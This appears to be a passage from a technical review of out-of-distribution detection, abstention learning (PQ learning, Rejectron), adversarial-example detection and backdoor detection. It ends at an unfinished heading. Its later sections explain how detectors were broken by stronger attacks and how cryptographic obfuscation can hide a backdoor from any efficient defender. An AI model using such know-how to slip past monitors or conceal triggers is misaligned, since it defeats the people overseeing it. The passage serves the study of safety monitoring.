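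Showing the model some outside examples during training helps only partly. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognized bottles and cans as outside, but not hamsters and mice. They also tried training a network to be uncertain on a large set of outside images. This improved detection on most of their tests with new categories, but it made the network generalize less well to familiar objects whose appearance had changed, reducing accuracy on them by more than 10 percent.

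### Novelty and error

Even a perfect novelty detector can miss a network's errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) simulated such a detector, which was possible because the researchers knew which test images were novel. They combined three standard image collections with nine kinds of outside data each, using two network designs, for 54 scenarios. When the outside images belonged to new categories, the perfect detector still missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in most scenarios, because the network also made mistakes on ordinary images. It missed a larger share when the outside images were familiar ones that the researchers had blurred, brightened or manipulated to fool the network.

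The perfect detector also rejected correct answers. One network's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent to 80.4 percent when the researchers doubled the brightness of the images, and to 37.9 percent at four times the brightness. Counting the images at double brightness as outside makes the detector reject about four correct answers for every error it prevents, while counting them as inside lets all their errors through. There is no obvious boundary between inside and outside in these accuracies.

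Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should judge monitors by whether they catch errors. They define the "model scope" of a network *f* as the set of inputs *x* for which *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*), where Ω gives the correct answer. A perfect monitor rejects every input outside this set. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same target because doing so avoids ambiguity over what counts as novel.

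I find this the better target for most classifiers, but it puts a heavy burden on Ω.

The chest pain message is within the assistant's scope if the correct answer is "move the appointment to next week", but outside it if the correct answer includes asking about the pain. The developers have to decide which answer is correct before they can count errors, and a developer who forgot about symptoms when writing the tests will probably forget them again when making this decision. The definition also treats every error alike, whether it wastes ten minutes of a patient's time or endangers her life.

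### Two descriptions of one domain

An engineer describes a driving domain in terms of weather, road type and time of day, while a vision model receives arrays of numbers. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that relying too much on the human description gives false confidence. In their example, an object detector labelled street art on a building as a bus. No ordinary list of driving conditions would identify that wall as difficult. Fog and rain, which make driving hard for people, don't necessarily make a given image hard for a given model.

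The runway experiment offers some support. Dario and colleagues' declared domain requires clear daylight and excludes fog. In a second test, they added artificial fog and other defects to the images. In the heaviest fog, the network made errors on 29.3 percent of images, compared with 20.2 percent in the original test. The strongest grainy noise, such as a faulty sensor might produce, raised the error rate to 81.6 percent. The two scales of severity are not strictly comparable, but the fog, which the engineers had thought to exclude, caused far fewer errors than the noise. The novelty monitor rejected about 95 percent of the images in heavy fog, most of which the network had handled correctly.

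Even the developers' own data may not match the written description. When Dario and colleagues checked their 12,212 training images against the landing cone, only about 64 percent fell inside it. They removed the rest before training. They could not check the weather, because the dataset did not record it.

Ryan and McDermid propose designing the model from the human description, then probing the trained model to find the domain in which it actually works. Safety engineers would use the gaps between the two to design better detectors or other protections, and would retrain the model only if a gap posed a severe risk that they could not handle more effectively in another way. This approach considers harm as well as error. But it requires translating the model's internal representation back into terms such as "wet road at dusk", and Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible that is.

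### Tests for harmful shift

Some researchers have tried to build the model's behavior into the test. They usually look at a batch of recent inputs and ask whether the change in them will make the model less accurate, which ordinary tests for distribution shift cannot predict. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) gives an example from census data, in which the original group was men and the shifted group was women. The inputs differed substantially, so a test that ignores the labels would raise an alarm, but the model's accuracy was 9.5 percentage points higher on the women.

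Correct answers are often missing or arrive late. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) get around this problem in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* by training new classifiers to disagree with the one in use.

1. Take a small batch of new inputs, without labels, and record the deployed classifier's answers.
2. Train another classifier of the same type to give correct answers on the original training data but different answers on the new batch. Set the weights so that disagreeing on the entire batch counts for less than getting one more training example right.
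3. Repeat this up to five times, each time using only the inputs on which no classifier has yet disagreed.
4. Do the same with batches of fresh inputs from the original source, to see how much disagreement arises when nothing has shifted.
5. Raise an alarm if the new batch produces more disagreement than 95 percent of those comparison batches.

If the training data determine the right answers for the new inputs, a second classifier cannot disagree with the deployed one on those inputs without also doing worse on familiar data. If it can easily disagree, several rules fit the training data equally well but give different answers on the new inputs, as with the coffee robot and the vase. The deployed classifier may have learned the right rule, but the training data don't guarantee it.

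With only ten tissue images from a different hospital, the method detected the shift 97 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the best alternative, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. With ten records from a heart disease dataset, the figures were 45 and 15 percent. On a subtler shift between two collections of small photographs, it barely beat the alternatives, 37 percent to 33. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that the method may miss harmful shifts when the type of classifier is too limited for the task.

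Other tests estimate errors more directly. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) trains a second model to predict the first one's errors, which brings back the regress of detectors. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the observed change in older data with known labels and measures the model's performance on that data. This requires working out whether the population has changed or the data pipeline has broken, because both can produce the same shift in the numbers.

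"Harmful" in this literature means that accuracy falls. One mishandled heart attack among a thousand bookings would hardly lower average accuracy, and a test that runs on batches of messages cannot stop a single message before the assistant acts on it.

### Choosing a target

Developers can write down a purpose without knowing anything about the model, but the runway figures show that the resulting boundary may have little to do with where the model fails. They can also partly judge harm in advance. A doctor could tell the practice which symptoms are dangerous, and the assistant could pass on every message that mentions one. This caution may be sensible, but it adds false rejections. To reduce them safely, the practice would need to know how reliably the assistant handles such messages.

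The choice between novelty and error as the target depends more directly on how the model generalizes. Rejecting novel inputs makes sense if the model tends to fail on them, but is wasteful if the model generalizes well. Ginsberg and colleagues write that the set of distributions on which a model generalizes is "difficult to characterize" and depends on its design, training method and data. Developers therefore need some knowledge of where the task model generalizes to choose a useful target, but they drew the envelope because they lacked that knowledge.

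The booking in an untested language is a small example. Whether the detector should stop messages in Portuguese depends on how well the assistant handles them. The practice can find out by testing several hundred, but the results would also let it approve or exclude the language with a simple rule.

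## Is recognizing the edge easier to learn than acting well beyond it?

Suppose a system has to answer yes or no for any number on a line. The right answer is yes between some lower and upper limit and no everywhere else. The developers don't know the limits. Their examples where the answer is yes span 2 to 5, and they have two where it is no, at 0 and 8.

Every number between 2 and 5 must be a yes, because an interval that contains 2 and 5 contains everything between them. Every number below 0 must be a no, because an interval that reached from there to 2 would have to include 0. By the same reasoning, every number above 8 is a no. Only the numbers between 0 and 2 and between 5 and 8 are in doubt. A system that abstains on those and answers everywhere else makes no errors, whatever numbers it is given.

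A system that answers everywhere cannot offer this guarantee. The intervals from 2 to 5 and from 2 to 7 both fit all the examples, but they give different answers at 6. More examples between 2 and 5 would not rule out either interval, and if most of the numbers in use lie near 6, the system could be wrong most of the time. In this example, recognizing the edge is easier than acting beyond it, because the data show which numbers are in doubt but not the right answers for them.

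Now suppose the truth may consist of two separate intervals. If the system still assumes one, it answers no at 20, which is wrong if the second interval runs from 19 to 21. It may also be wrong at 3.5 if the nearest known examples are at 3 and 4 and the truth has a gap between them. The developers could allow for two intervals, but then every number except the known examples is in doubt, because a second interval could cover any distant number and there could be a gap between any two neighbouring examples. A system that abstains whenever it is in doubt would then answer only on its training examples.

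The data are the same in both cases. The system could answer correctly at 20 or at 1,000 because it assumed that the truth is a single interval, and no examples between 0 and 8 could have confirmed that assumption.

### Tolerating a few errors

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, point out that a learner that abstains whenever the training data don't determine the answer may abstain on every input, even without distribution shift. A useful learner has to risk some errors, and it helps to know which uncertain inputs actually occur.

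Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, get this information from unlabelled deployment inputs, meaning inputs from actual use without the right answers. Suppose again that the numbers whose right answer is yes form a single interval, but every training example is a no. The interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring examples, or beyond the last example on either side, so every new number is in doubt. But the learner can count the deployment inputs in each of these gaps, including the two at the ends. If it declines to answer in gaps that hold more than ten and answers no everywhere else, it makes at most ten errors on those inputs, because the yes interval fits inside one gap.

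Goldwasser and colleagues generalize this idea into a framework called PQ learning. *P* is the distribution of training inputs and *Q* the distribution of deployment inputs, and the two may differ in any way. *C* is the set of rules that the developers consider possible, and the true rule *f* is one of them. The learner receives *n* labelled examples from *P* and *n* unlabelled ones from *Q*. It returns a classifier *h* and a set *S* of inputs that it accepts, and it abstains on all others. Two probabilities measure its performance:

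- err_Q is the probability that an input from *Q* lies in *S* and *h* gets it wrong.
- rej_P is the probability that an input from *P* lies outside *S*.

A learner PQ-learns *C* if, for every *P*, every *Q* and every *f* in *C*, the sum err_Q + rej_P is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner must achieve this for any positive ε and δ, with the number of examples and the running time growing at most polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. A learner that rejects everything fails because its rej_P is 1.

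Here err_Q includes all errors on accepted inputs, even familiar ones. PQ learning is therefore a theory of catching errors, one of the four targets for a detector, rather than novelty.

### How Rejectron works

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, chooses what to reject by looking for rules that fit the training data equally well but disagree about deployment.

1. Train a classifier *h* that makes no mistakes on the labelled examples, and start by accepting every input.
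2. Search *C* for a rival that agrees with *h* on all the labelled examples but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted deployment examples as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a fraction ε of the deployment sample, reject every input on which they disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and return *h* together with the set of inputs still accepted.

Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the deployment sample, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. Ginsberg and colleagues' test for harmful shift also trains classifiers to disagree, but it flags a whole batch, whereas Rejectron rejects individual inputs.

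In the interval example, let *h* be the interval from 2 to 5 and let the tolerance ε be 5 percent. Suppose 3 of 100 sampled deployment inputs fall in the doubtful stretches between 0 and 2 and between 5 and 8. The rival that differs most from *h* runs from just above 0 to just below 8, and it classifies those three inputs differently. Since 3 percent is below ε, Rejectron stops and answers everywhere, with at most three errors in the sample. If 30 inputs fall between 5 and 8 instead, the same rival differs from *h* on at least 30 inputs, and Rejectron rejects both stretches.

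This limits errors because the true rule *f* is one of the possible rivals, since it belongs to *C* and agrees with *h* on the labelled examples. If *h* were wrong on accepted inputs that made up more than a fraction ε of the sample, *f* would disagree with it there, and the search could not stop. The learner does not need to know which rival is true. Rejections stay low on *P* because Rejectron accepts every labelled example, and a set that contains all of a large sample from *P* will probably leave out few new examples from *P*.

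The proof fails if *f* is not in *C*. If *f* includes a second interval from 19 to 21 but *C* contains only single intervals, every rival that contains 2 and 5 and leaves out 8 also leaves out 20. These rivals all agree with *h* at 20, so Rejectron outputs no there, even if most deployment inputs lie there. The developers can restore the guarantee by adding pairs of intervals to *C*. Rejectron then needs more data but remains useful, unlike the system that abstained on every doubtful input.

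### How much data it needs

The amount of data needed depends on how flexible the rules in *C* are. A standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs on which rules in *C* can produce every possible pattern of answers. For single intervals, *d* is 2, because an interval can produce any pattern on two numbers but cannot produce yes, no, yes on three numbers in increasing order. For rules made of up to two intervals, *d* is 4.

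Without distribution shift, a classifier that fits *n* labelled examples has an error rate of order *d*/*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors. Rejectron's error and rejection rates are of order √(*d*/*n*). With *d* = 10, reaching a rate of 1 percent takes on the order of 1,000 labelled examples in ordinary learning and 100,000 in PQ learning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some sets of rules no algorithm can improve on the square-root rate, even with unlimited unlabelled examples.

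The constants in their theorem weaken the guarantee further. For single intervals, with 10,000 examples of each kind, the theorem guarantees with 95 percent probability that the algorithm rejects at most about 13 percent of training inputs and errs on at most about 26 percent of inputs in deployment. With a million of each, these limits fall to about 1.5 and 3 percent. The limits are worst-case, so the algorithm may do far better in practice. But a large neural network has such a high VC dimension that the theorem guarantees nothing at realistic sample sizes.

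### Why it needs deployment inputs

The unlabelled examples from *Q* are necessary because a trained classifier will usually be wrong somewhere, and the training data can't show whether the deployment inputs cluster there. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system that learned to find abnormalities in lung scans made before 2019. It may classify each scan showing COVID-19 as normal, but a dense cluster of similar new scans is suspicious.

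They also ran a small experiment with handwritten letters, training on only lower-case letters and testing on a mix of lower and upper case. A variant of Rejectron that uses no training labels achieved high accuracy on the letters it accepted, and most of the letters it rejected were capitals.

PQ learning handles situations that nobody foresaw, in the sense that nobody had to tell the algorithm about capital letters in advance. But it can handle such a situation only after a sample of it has arrived. A medical practice could collect its messages and run the algorithm every night, which would help with a new kind of message from the second day on but would not protect the first such message.

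The guarantee also may not protect rare messages. If five of the practice's 1,000 daily messages mention a worrying symptom, a learner with a tolerance of 1 percent could accept and mishandle all five and still meet its guarantee, because they make up only 0.5 percent of the total. Lowering the tolerance ε to 0.1 percent would take on the order of *d*/ε² labelled examples, or a million times *d*.

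### The price in rejections

PQ learning limits rejections on training inputs, although the practice would care more about rejections in deployment. No learner can promise few of those for every *Q*, since it sometimes should reject most of what it receives. Goldwasser and colleagues show instead that

rej_Q ≤ rej_P + |P − Q|,

where |P − Q| is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The inequality holds because one can draw an input from *Q* by drawing one from *P* and then replacing it with probability |P − Q|. The result is a rejected input only if the original was one or a replacement took place.

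Suppose the developers tested the appointment assistant only in English, but 30 percent of the messages in use are in Portuguese and the rest are English messages like those in the tests. The distance is then 0.3. If the learner rejects 1 percent of training inputs, it may reject up to 31 percent of messages in use, even if the assistant handles Portuguese well.

With detailed inputs such as photographs, the bound can become useless. A new camera with slightly different sensor noise could produce images that almost never occur with the old one. The distance would then be close to 1, and the guarantee would hold even if the system rejected everything, although the scenes had not changed. Rejectron would not necessarily do this, because it rejects an image only if rival classifiers disagree about it.

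A companion result is more useful where the training and deployment distributions overlap. An input is moderately familiar if it is at most five times as common in deployment as in training. Rejected inputs that are moderately familiar make up at most 5 × rej_P of all deployment inputs, or 5 percent if rej_P is 1 percent.

A model can also reject inputs from some groups more often than others. Goldwasser and colleagues mention commercial systems that classified gender from photographs and were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because most faces in the training data were light-skinned. They advise against PQ learning in such a case and recommend collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning at all.

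Kalai and Kanade avoid the square root by giving each abstention a fixed penalty α, where an error has a penalty of 1. Their algorithm chooses abstentions to minimize the worst-case total penalty on the deployment sample, over all rules in *C* that fit the labelled examples. The expected penalty per input is at most α × |P − Q| plus a term of order *d*/*n*, as in ordinary learning. If α is 0.1 and |P − Q| is 0.3, the shift adds at most 0.03. A learner that was given the exact region where the two distributions differ, and abstained there, would have essentially the same guarantee.

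### The price in computing time

To search for a rival, Rejectron needs a subroutine that finds the rule in *C* with the fewest mistakes on any set of labelled examples, including sets that no rule fits. Learning from such data is called agnostic learning, and it is intractable for some very simple sets of rules. Ordinary learning, or PAC learning (for "probably approximately correct"), assumes that some rule in *C* fits the data perfectly, which often makes the computation much easier.

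Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, give evidence that the difficulty of PQ learning lies between the two. They prove it equivalent to "reliable learning", in which the labels may be wrong and the learner must almost never make one kind of mistake, such as a false positive. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, divides the inputs by the trained classifier's answer. Within each part, it trains further classifiers to flag deployment inputs but almost no training inputs, and it rejects whatever they flag.

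Two families of rules show why the difficulty seems to be intermediate. A parity rule depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. Kalai and Kanade show that parities are PQ-learnable, but nobody knows an efficient way to learn them from noisy labels, and several cryptographic systems rely on that being hard. A conjunction is true if every condition on some list holds. Conjunctions are easy to learn without shift, but an efficient PQ learner for them would solve the long-standing open problem of learning rules of the form "this list of conditions holds, or that one, or that one". So even where the task is easy to learn, learning when to abstain may be much harder.

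Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) show in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that a coarser detector, which only accepts or rejects a whole batch of inputs, doesn't generally save computation. They convert any efficient learner that rejects whole batches into an efficient one that rejects single inputs, provided that neither relies on assumptions about the distributions. The batch version is therefore just as hard, even for halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of measurements with a threshold.

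Developers can make the problem easier by assuming more about the training data. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) give much faster PQ learners for halfspaces and several other sets of rules when the training inputs follow a standard distribution, such as a bell curve in many dimensions. They assume nothing about the distribution of deployment inputs. Making assumptions only about the training data is reasonable because developers can examine that data before release. A newer method, in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), fits a polynomial to the training data and then filters the deployment inputs. Klivans and colleagues show that a learner can also PQ-learn halfspaces efficiently, whatever the distributions, if it can choose inputs and get the right answers for them before deployment.

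### Sequences of actions

A car or a software agent takes a sequence of actions, and each action affects the situations that follow. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, extend PQ learning to this sequential case. The learner sees an expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the expert's situations in the new one. For example, a developer might have full records from its own fleet but only dashcam footage from another city, which shows good driving without the steering commands.

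The learner returns a policy for choosing actions and a rule for when to stop. The rule must rarely stop the policy in the training environment, and in the new environment the policy must do nearly as well as the expert until the rule stops it. Running Rejectron separately at every step would achieve this, but the number of demonstrations needed would grow with the square of the number of steps.

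Goel and colleagues' algorithm, SeqRejectron, instead evaluates the whole sequence. Its simplest version keeps every policy that matches all of the expert's recorded actions, then chooses one to drive and a small set of others as validators. The car stops as soon as any validator would take a different action from the driving policy.

A small panel is enough by symmetry. If 19 validators and the expert's own policy are drawn at random from the same pool, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the driving policy. The expert therefore disagrees before all the validators at most 5 percent of the time. A result from game theory extends this to an expert whose policy is not a random draw.

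If policies always choose the same action in the same situation, the rate of stopping in training is of order √(log |Π|/*n*), where |Π| is the number of policies under consideration. The extra cost in the new environment is of the same order, multiplied by the maximum cost of a trip. If that maximum and |Π| are fixed, longer trips do not require more demonstrations. If policies choose at random between actions, the number of labelled demonstrations must grow at least as fast as 1/ε³, rather than 1/ε².

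The limit on stopping in the new environment is also looser than the limit for single decisions. It includes the distance between the environments and an extra penalty, because the car's own actions can take it into situations the expert would have avoided.

Goel and colleagues illustrate their aim with a car that learned to drive on dry, sunny roads and pulls over when it encounters a blizzard. To get the guarantee, however, the developers would need footage of experts driving in blizzards. The footage need not be labeled with the right actions, but someone must already have recorded the new conditions.

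### When detection is impossible to learn

Most detectors have to work without any such sample. In the standard theory of out-of-distribution detection, the learner sees only inside examples and must tell inside inputs from outside ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when this is learnable. They require that, as the number of inside examples grows, the error rate approach the lowest that any detector in a given set could achieve, whatever the inside and outside distributions are.

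Without restrictions on the distributions, they prove it impossible for any set of detectors that offers a real choice. The difficulty arises when the distributions overlap. Suppose both tested and untested kinds of conversation can begin with the message "Hello, are you there?" The best way to classify this message depends on how often each kind occurs, which can't be learned from examples of tested conversations alone.

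Fang and colleagues show that, even without overlap, detection remains unlearnable if the set of detectors has a finite VC dimension, every input has some detector in the set that would reject it, and there is no limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept. Common neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension. In ordinary learning, this normally means that enough examples will identify a good classifier. It doesn't help here because the training examples include none from outside the envelope.

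Fang and colleagues also identify cases where detection is learnable. If the inside and outside distributions don't overlap, fully connected neural networks can learn detection exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, but there are so many possible photographs that the result offers little practical assurance. Detection can also succeed if there are only finitely many possible inside distributions and, for each one, a single detector is nearly the best both on inside inputs and against every possible outside distribution. The paper concludes that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

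### What makes detection learnable

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, get more favorable results by relaxing the definition of learning. Learning is "uniform" if developers can state in advance a number of examples that is enough for every distribution they allow. It is "non-uniform" if the learner always ends up with a good detector, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the distribution and can't be bounded in advance.

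| Assumption about the inputs | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inside and outside do not overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| At least a known distance separates them | Possible | Possible if the inside region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and a known limit on how sharply the inside or outside density changes | Possible | Possible if the inside region has a known maximum size |
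| No overlap, and the inside region is convex (has no dents or holes) | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
| As in the row above, and the inside inputs have a density | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions |

The impossibility in the top row strengthens Fang and colleagues' result because it holds for any set of detectors. Garov and Chaudhuri's proof uses detectors that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. If all outside inputs have that one value, a perfect detector exists, but inside examples cannot identify the value because it could be any number that has not come up yet. This set of detectors has a VC dimension of 1, which disproves Fang and colleagues' conjecture that detection is learnable whenever a set this simple contains a perfect detector.

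Garov and Chaudhuri also show that if a fraction α of inputs come from outside, no method can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α) for all non-overlapping distributions. In the invented figures for the medical practice, 2 percent of messages fell outside the envelope, so the limit is 1.96 percent. A detector that accepted everything would have an error rate of 2 percent. Without stronger assumptions, therefore, no detector can guarantee the practice more than a tiny benefit.

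This changes if every outside input is known to lie more than a distance τ from every inside input. A detector can then accept everything within τ of an inside example and reject the rest. It makes no false acceptances, even with few examples, and its false rejections decline as examples fill the inside region. The kernel rule for aircraft data also relied on closeness, but its developers had no such τ to justify their boundary. For messages, τ may not exist, because "Chest pain since the weekend" can be closer in wording to an ordinary reason for rescheduling than two ordinary reasons are to each other.

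The convex case shows why dimension matters. On a line, accepting everything between the lowest and highest inside examples works well, as it did between 2 and 5. In two dimensions, suppose nearly all inside inputs lie on the rim of a disc. The convex hull of any finite number of them is a polygon that touches the rim only at its corners. A detector that accepted only the hull would therefore make no false acceptances but would reject nearly all new inside inputs.

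Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data and the usual benchmarks have favorable properties, such as clear separation. If so, a good benchmark result is evidence that a detector will work in deployment only if the deployment data have those properties too.

### The sense in which recognition is easier

The positive and negative theorems are compatible because they concern different tasks. A PQ learner has a sample of deployment inputs and a set of candidate rules that includes the true one. It may accept unfamiliar inputs if it answers them correctly, and its guarantee allows more rejections as deployment differs more from training. The detectors in the impossibility theorems have no deployment sample. They must tell whether an input came from the training distribution or from elsewhere, and mistakes in either direction count as errors.

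Identifying the source of an input can be harder than responding to it correctly. In the interval example, the number 3 may come from training or from a different source. Nobody could tell which, but the right answer is yes in either case. A novelty detector may therefore have no way to classify an input that the task model would have handled correctly.

In PQ learning, recognizing when to abstain is easier than acting well beyond the envelope, but only in a narrow sense. Under arbitrary distribution shift, no amount of training data can guarantee correct answers everywhere, but a finite amount, together with deployment inputs, can guarantee few errors among the answers the system gives. Learning when to abstain still takes more data and computing time than learning the task inside the envelope. The comparison also assumes that abstaining does little or no harm, so it doesn't apply to a system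 whose fallback is dangerous.

Both tasks still depend on what the developers put into *C*. For the appointment assistant, they might include only rules that map a message to a calendar entry. Every rule that fits their tests would then treat the chest pain message as just a request to reschedule. Because these rules would all give the same output, Rejectron would accept such messages even if they made up a third of the deployment sample.

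## Does the answer change when outside inputs look ordinary?

Garov and Chaudhuri's most favorable results assumed that every outside input was at least a certain distance from every inside one. Some outside inputs are too similar to inside ones to meet this assumption. A person may word a forbidden request to resemble a permitted one, or the resemblance may be accidental, as when a patient mentions chest pain in an otherwise routine message.

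Theorists usually cover both accidental and deliberate cases by assuming an opponent who knows how the detector works and picks the inputs it handles worst. A detector that withstands this opponent will also handle accidental cases, but the reverse may not be true.

### Detecting errors and correcting them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Classifiers that resist such changes are difficult to build, so many researchers tried instead to detect the altered inputs and reject them, which looked easier. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proves that the two tasks are equivalent apart from computing time and a factor of two.

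The proof uses an idea from the theory of error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender repeats every bit three times, so that 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. If noise flips one or two of the three bits, the receiver sees a mixed string such as 110 and knows there was an error. The receiver can try to correct it by majority vote, which works after one flip but gives the wrong answer after two, as when 000 becomes 110. The code therefore detects up to two errors but corrects only one. In general, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many, rounded down.

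Tramèr applies this to images. His detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each altered version within ε. An ordinary classifier cannot reject inputs, so it is robust at a given distance only if it correctly labels every version within that distance.

Anyone who has a detector that is robust at ε can turn it into a classifier that is robust at ε/2:

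1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of the input for something the detector accepts, and output the label it gives there.

Suppose an attacker has moved an image *x* by at most ε/2. The search will always find an image the detector accepts, because the detector accepts *x* and *x* is within ε/2 of the altered image. The search may find a different image *x*′ first, but *x*′ is also within ε/2 of the altered image, so it is within ε of *x*. The detector is robust at that distance and did not reject *x*′, so the label it gives *x*′ is correct.

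The conversion also works in reverse, turning a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any input that has a neighbor within ε/2 with a different label. Suppose an attacker moves an image *x* by up to ε and the detector accepts the result. The point halfway between the two images is within ε/2 of the altered image, so both must have the same label. The halfway point is also within ε/2 of *x*, where the classifier is always right, so the accepted label is right too. This argument requires a halfway point, which exists for the usual ways of measuring distance between images but may not exist between two sentences that differ by a single word.

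Neither conversion requires more training data, since both use the existing model unchanged, but searching through the candidate images is difficult. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can change by up to 4 levels out of 255 in either direction, the number of candidate images has more than 2,900 digits. Tramèr considers the search intractable when the detector is a neural network, so his construction is not a practical way to build a classifier.

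### What 14 detectors implied

By this measure, recognition is easier than correct classification, but only by a factor of two in distance. Tramèr used this factor to check published results. If a detector works on 90 percent of CIFAR-10 images after changes of up to 8 levels, a classifier exists that works on 90 percent after changes of up to 4. The best classifier known at the time that was trained without extra data reached about 79 percent.

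He examined 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known, though none of the papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. One detector's figures implied 75 percent robust accuracy at a distance where the best classifier reached 30 percent. Another detector reportedly worked against changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit.

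Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the researchers tested their detectors against a fixed set of attacks and concluded that the detectors would resist all attacks. Other researchers later broke many of these detectors with stronger attacks.

Some methods come with a mathematical proof of their robustness, which rules out this mistake. Their results closely match the factor of two. One classifier had a proven robust accuracy of 39 percent at a certain distance, and one detector had 37 percent at twice that distance. When both distances were doubled, the classifier had 33 percent and the detector had 32 percent.

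The check does not prove that the other claims were false, because a classifier with unlimited search time might be that good. Tramèr doubts it because robust classifiers seemed to be limited by data rather than computing power, and his conversion adds no data.

### Where the equivalence stops

Tramèr's theorems cover small changes to inside inputs. They do not show how hard it is for the coffee robot to notice a vase, because a vase is not a slightly altered mug. The theorems also require a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two inputs is never greater than the total distance through a third. Tramèr notes that the usual measure for a sticker on an image, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not satisfy this.

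Another assumption is that a small change doesn't alter the right answer. The chest pain message violates this assumption, because half a sentence changes what the practice should do. If that half-sentence counted as a small change, a detector that accepted the message and moved the appointment would be robust by Tramèr's definition, because it would have given the same answer without the half-sentence.

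*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) found that tiny changes to an input could make novelty detectors accept outside inputs or reject familiar ones, and that training on worst-case examples reduced the problem.

Detection could also still be easier than classification for a system with limited computing time. For some artificial tasks, a robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm can find it. Tramèr points out that his equivalence does not show that detectors for these tasks are equally hard to find, because such a detector would imply only an inefficient classifier.

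### A game about altered functions

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) examine that possibility in a different setting, backdoor detection, in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. A backdoor is a modification that makes a model behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers, but as before on almost all others. The detector must recognize a trigger at run time.

Christiano and colleagues define the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender, with a set *F* of possible functions.

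1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from *F*.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks an altered function *f*\* from *F*. It must differ from *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which pair it has. It can read the complete description of the function and can call up further random examples.

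The set *F* is "defendable" if some method of detection nearly always wins, even against an attacker who knows the method.

In this game the outside input looks ordinary because the trigger comes from the same distribution as every other input. A novelty detector that used only the input would do no better than chance. Any evidence has to come from how the function processes the input.

The defender can win the game only if the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it before picking *f*, the original and altered functions could swap roles, and the defender would have no way to tell them apart.

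#### Without limits on computing time

A defender with unlimited computing time faces a problem about as hard as learning. The defender's chance of winning depends on the VC dimension *d*, the measure of flexibility that also governs how many examples a learner needs. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win with probability at least 1 − 15*d*ε, and that the attacker can limit any defender's chance to about 1 − (*d* − 1)ε/2, as long as that is above one half.

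If *d* = 10 and one input in 100,000 is altered, the defender wins at least 99.85 percent of the time. If *d* is one million, the guaranteed win rate is above 50 percent only when fewer than one input in 30 million is altered.

The defender achieves this guarantee by relearning the original function. It labels random inputs using the function it received, keeping the sample small enough that it probably contains no inputs whose answers were altered. The defender then learns from this sample and predicts what the original function would have answered for the input in question. It repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input as a trigger if most of the predictions differ from the received function's answer.

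#### With limits on computing time

Defence can be easier than learning when both must be efficient, meaning that their running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If an efficient algorithm can learn a set of functions, an efficient defender can also protect it, but the reverse does not hold. Christiano and colleagues construct a set of random functions that no efficient algorithm can learn, because the answers follow no pattern. Any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find an altered function that nearly matches the original, and the defender wins by default.

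This example is contrived, as they acknowledge. They know of no natural set of functions that is efficient to defend but not to learn.

Efficient defence is impossible for rich enough sets. Christiano and colleagues prove this for the set of all polynomial-size logic circuits, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Cryptographers can scramble a program so that it gives the same answers but no efficient analysis can reveal how it works. An attacker can use such scrambling to hide the alteration, even from a defender who has the whole program and the trigger.

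### Counting questions in a decision tree

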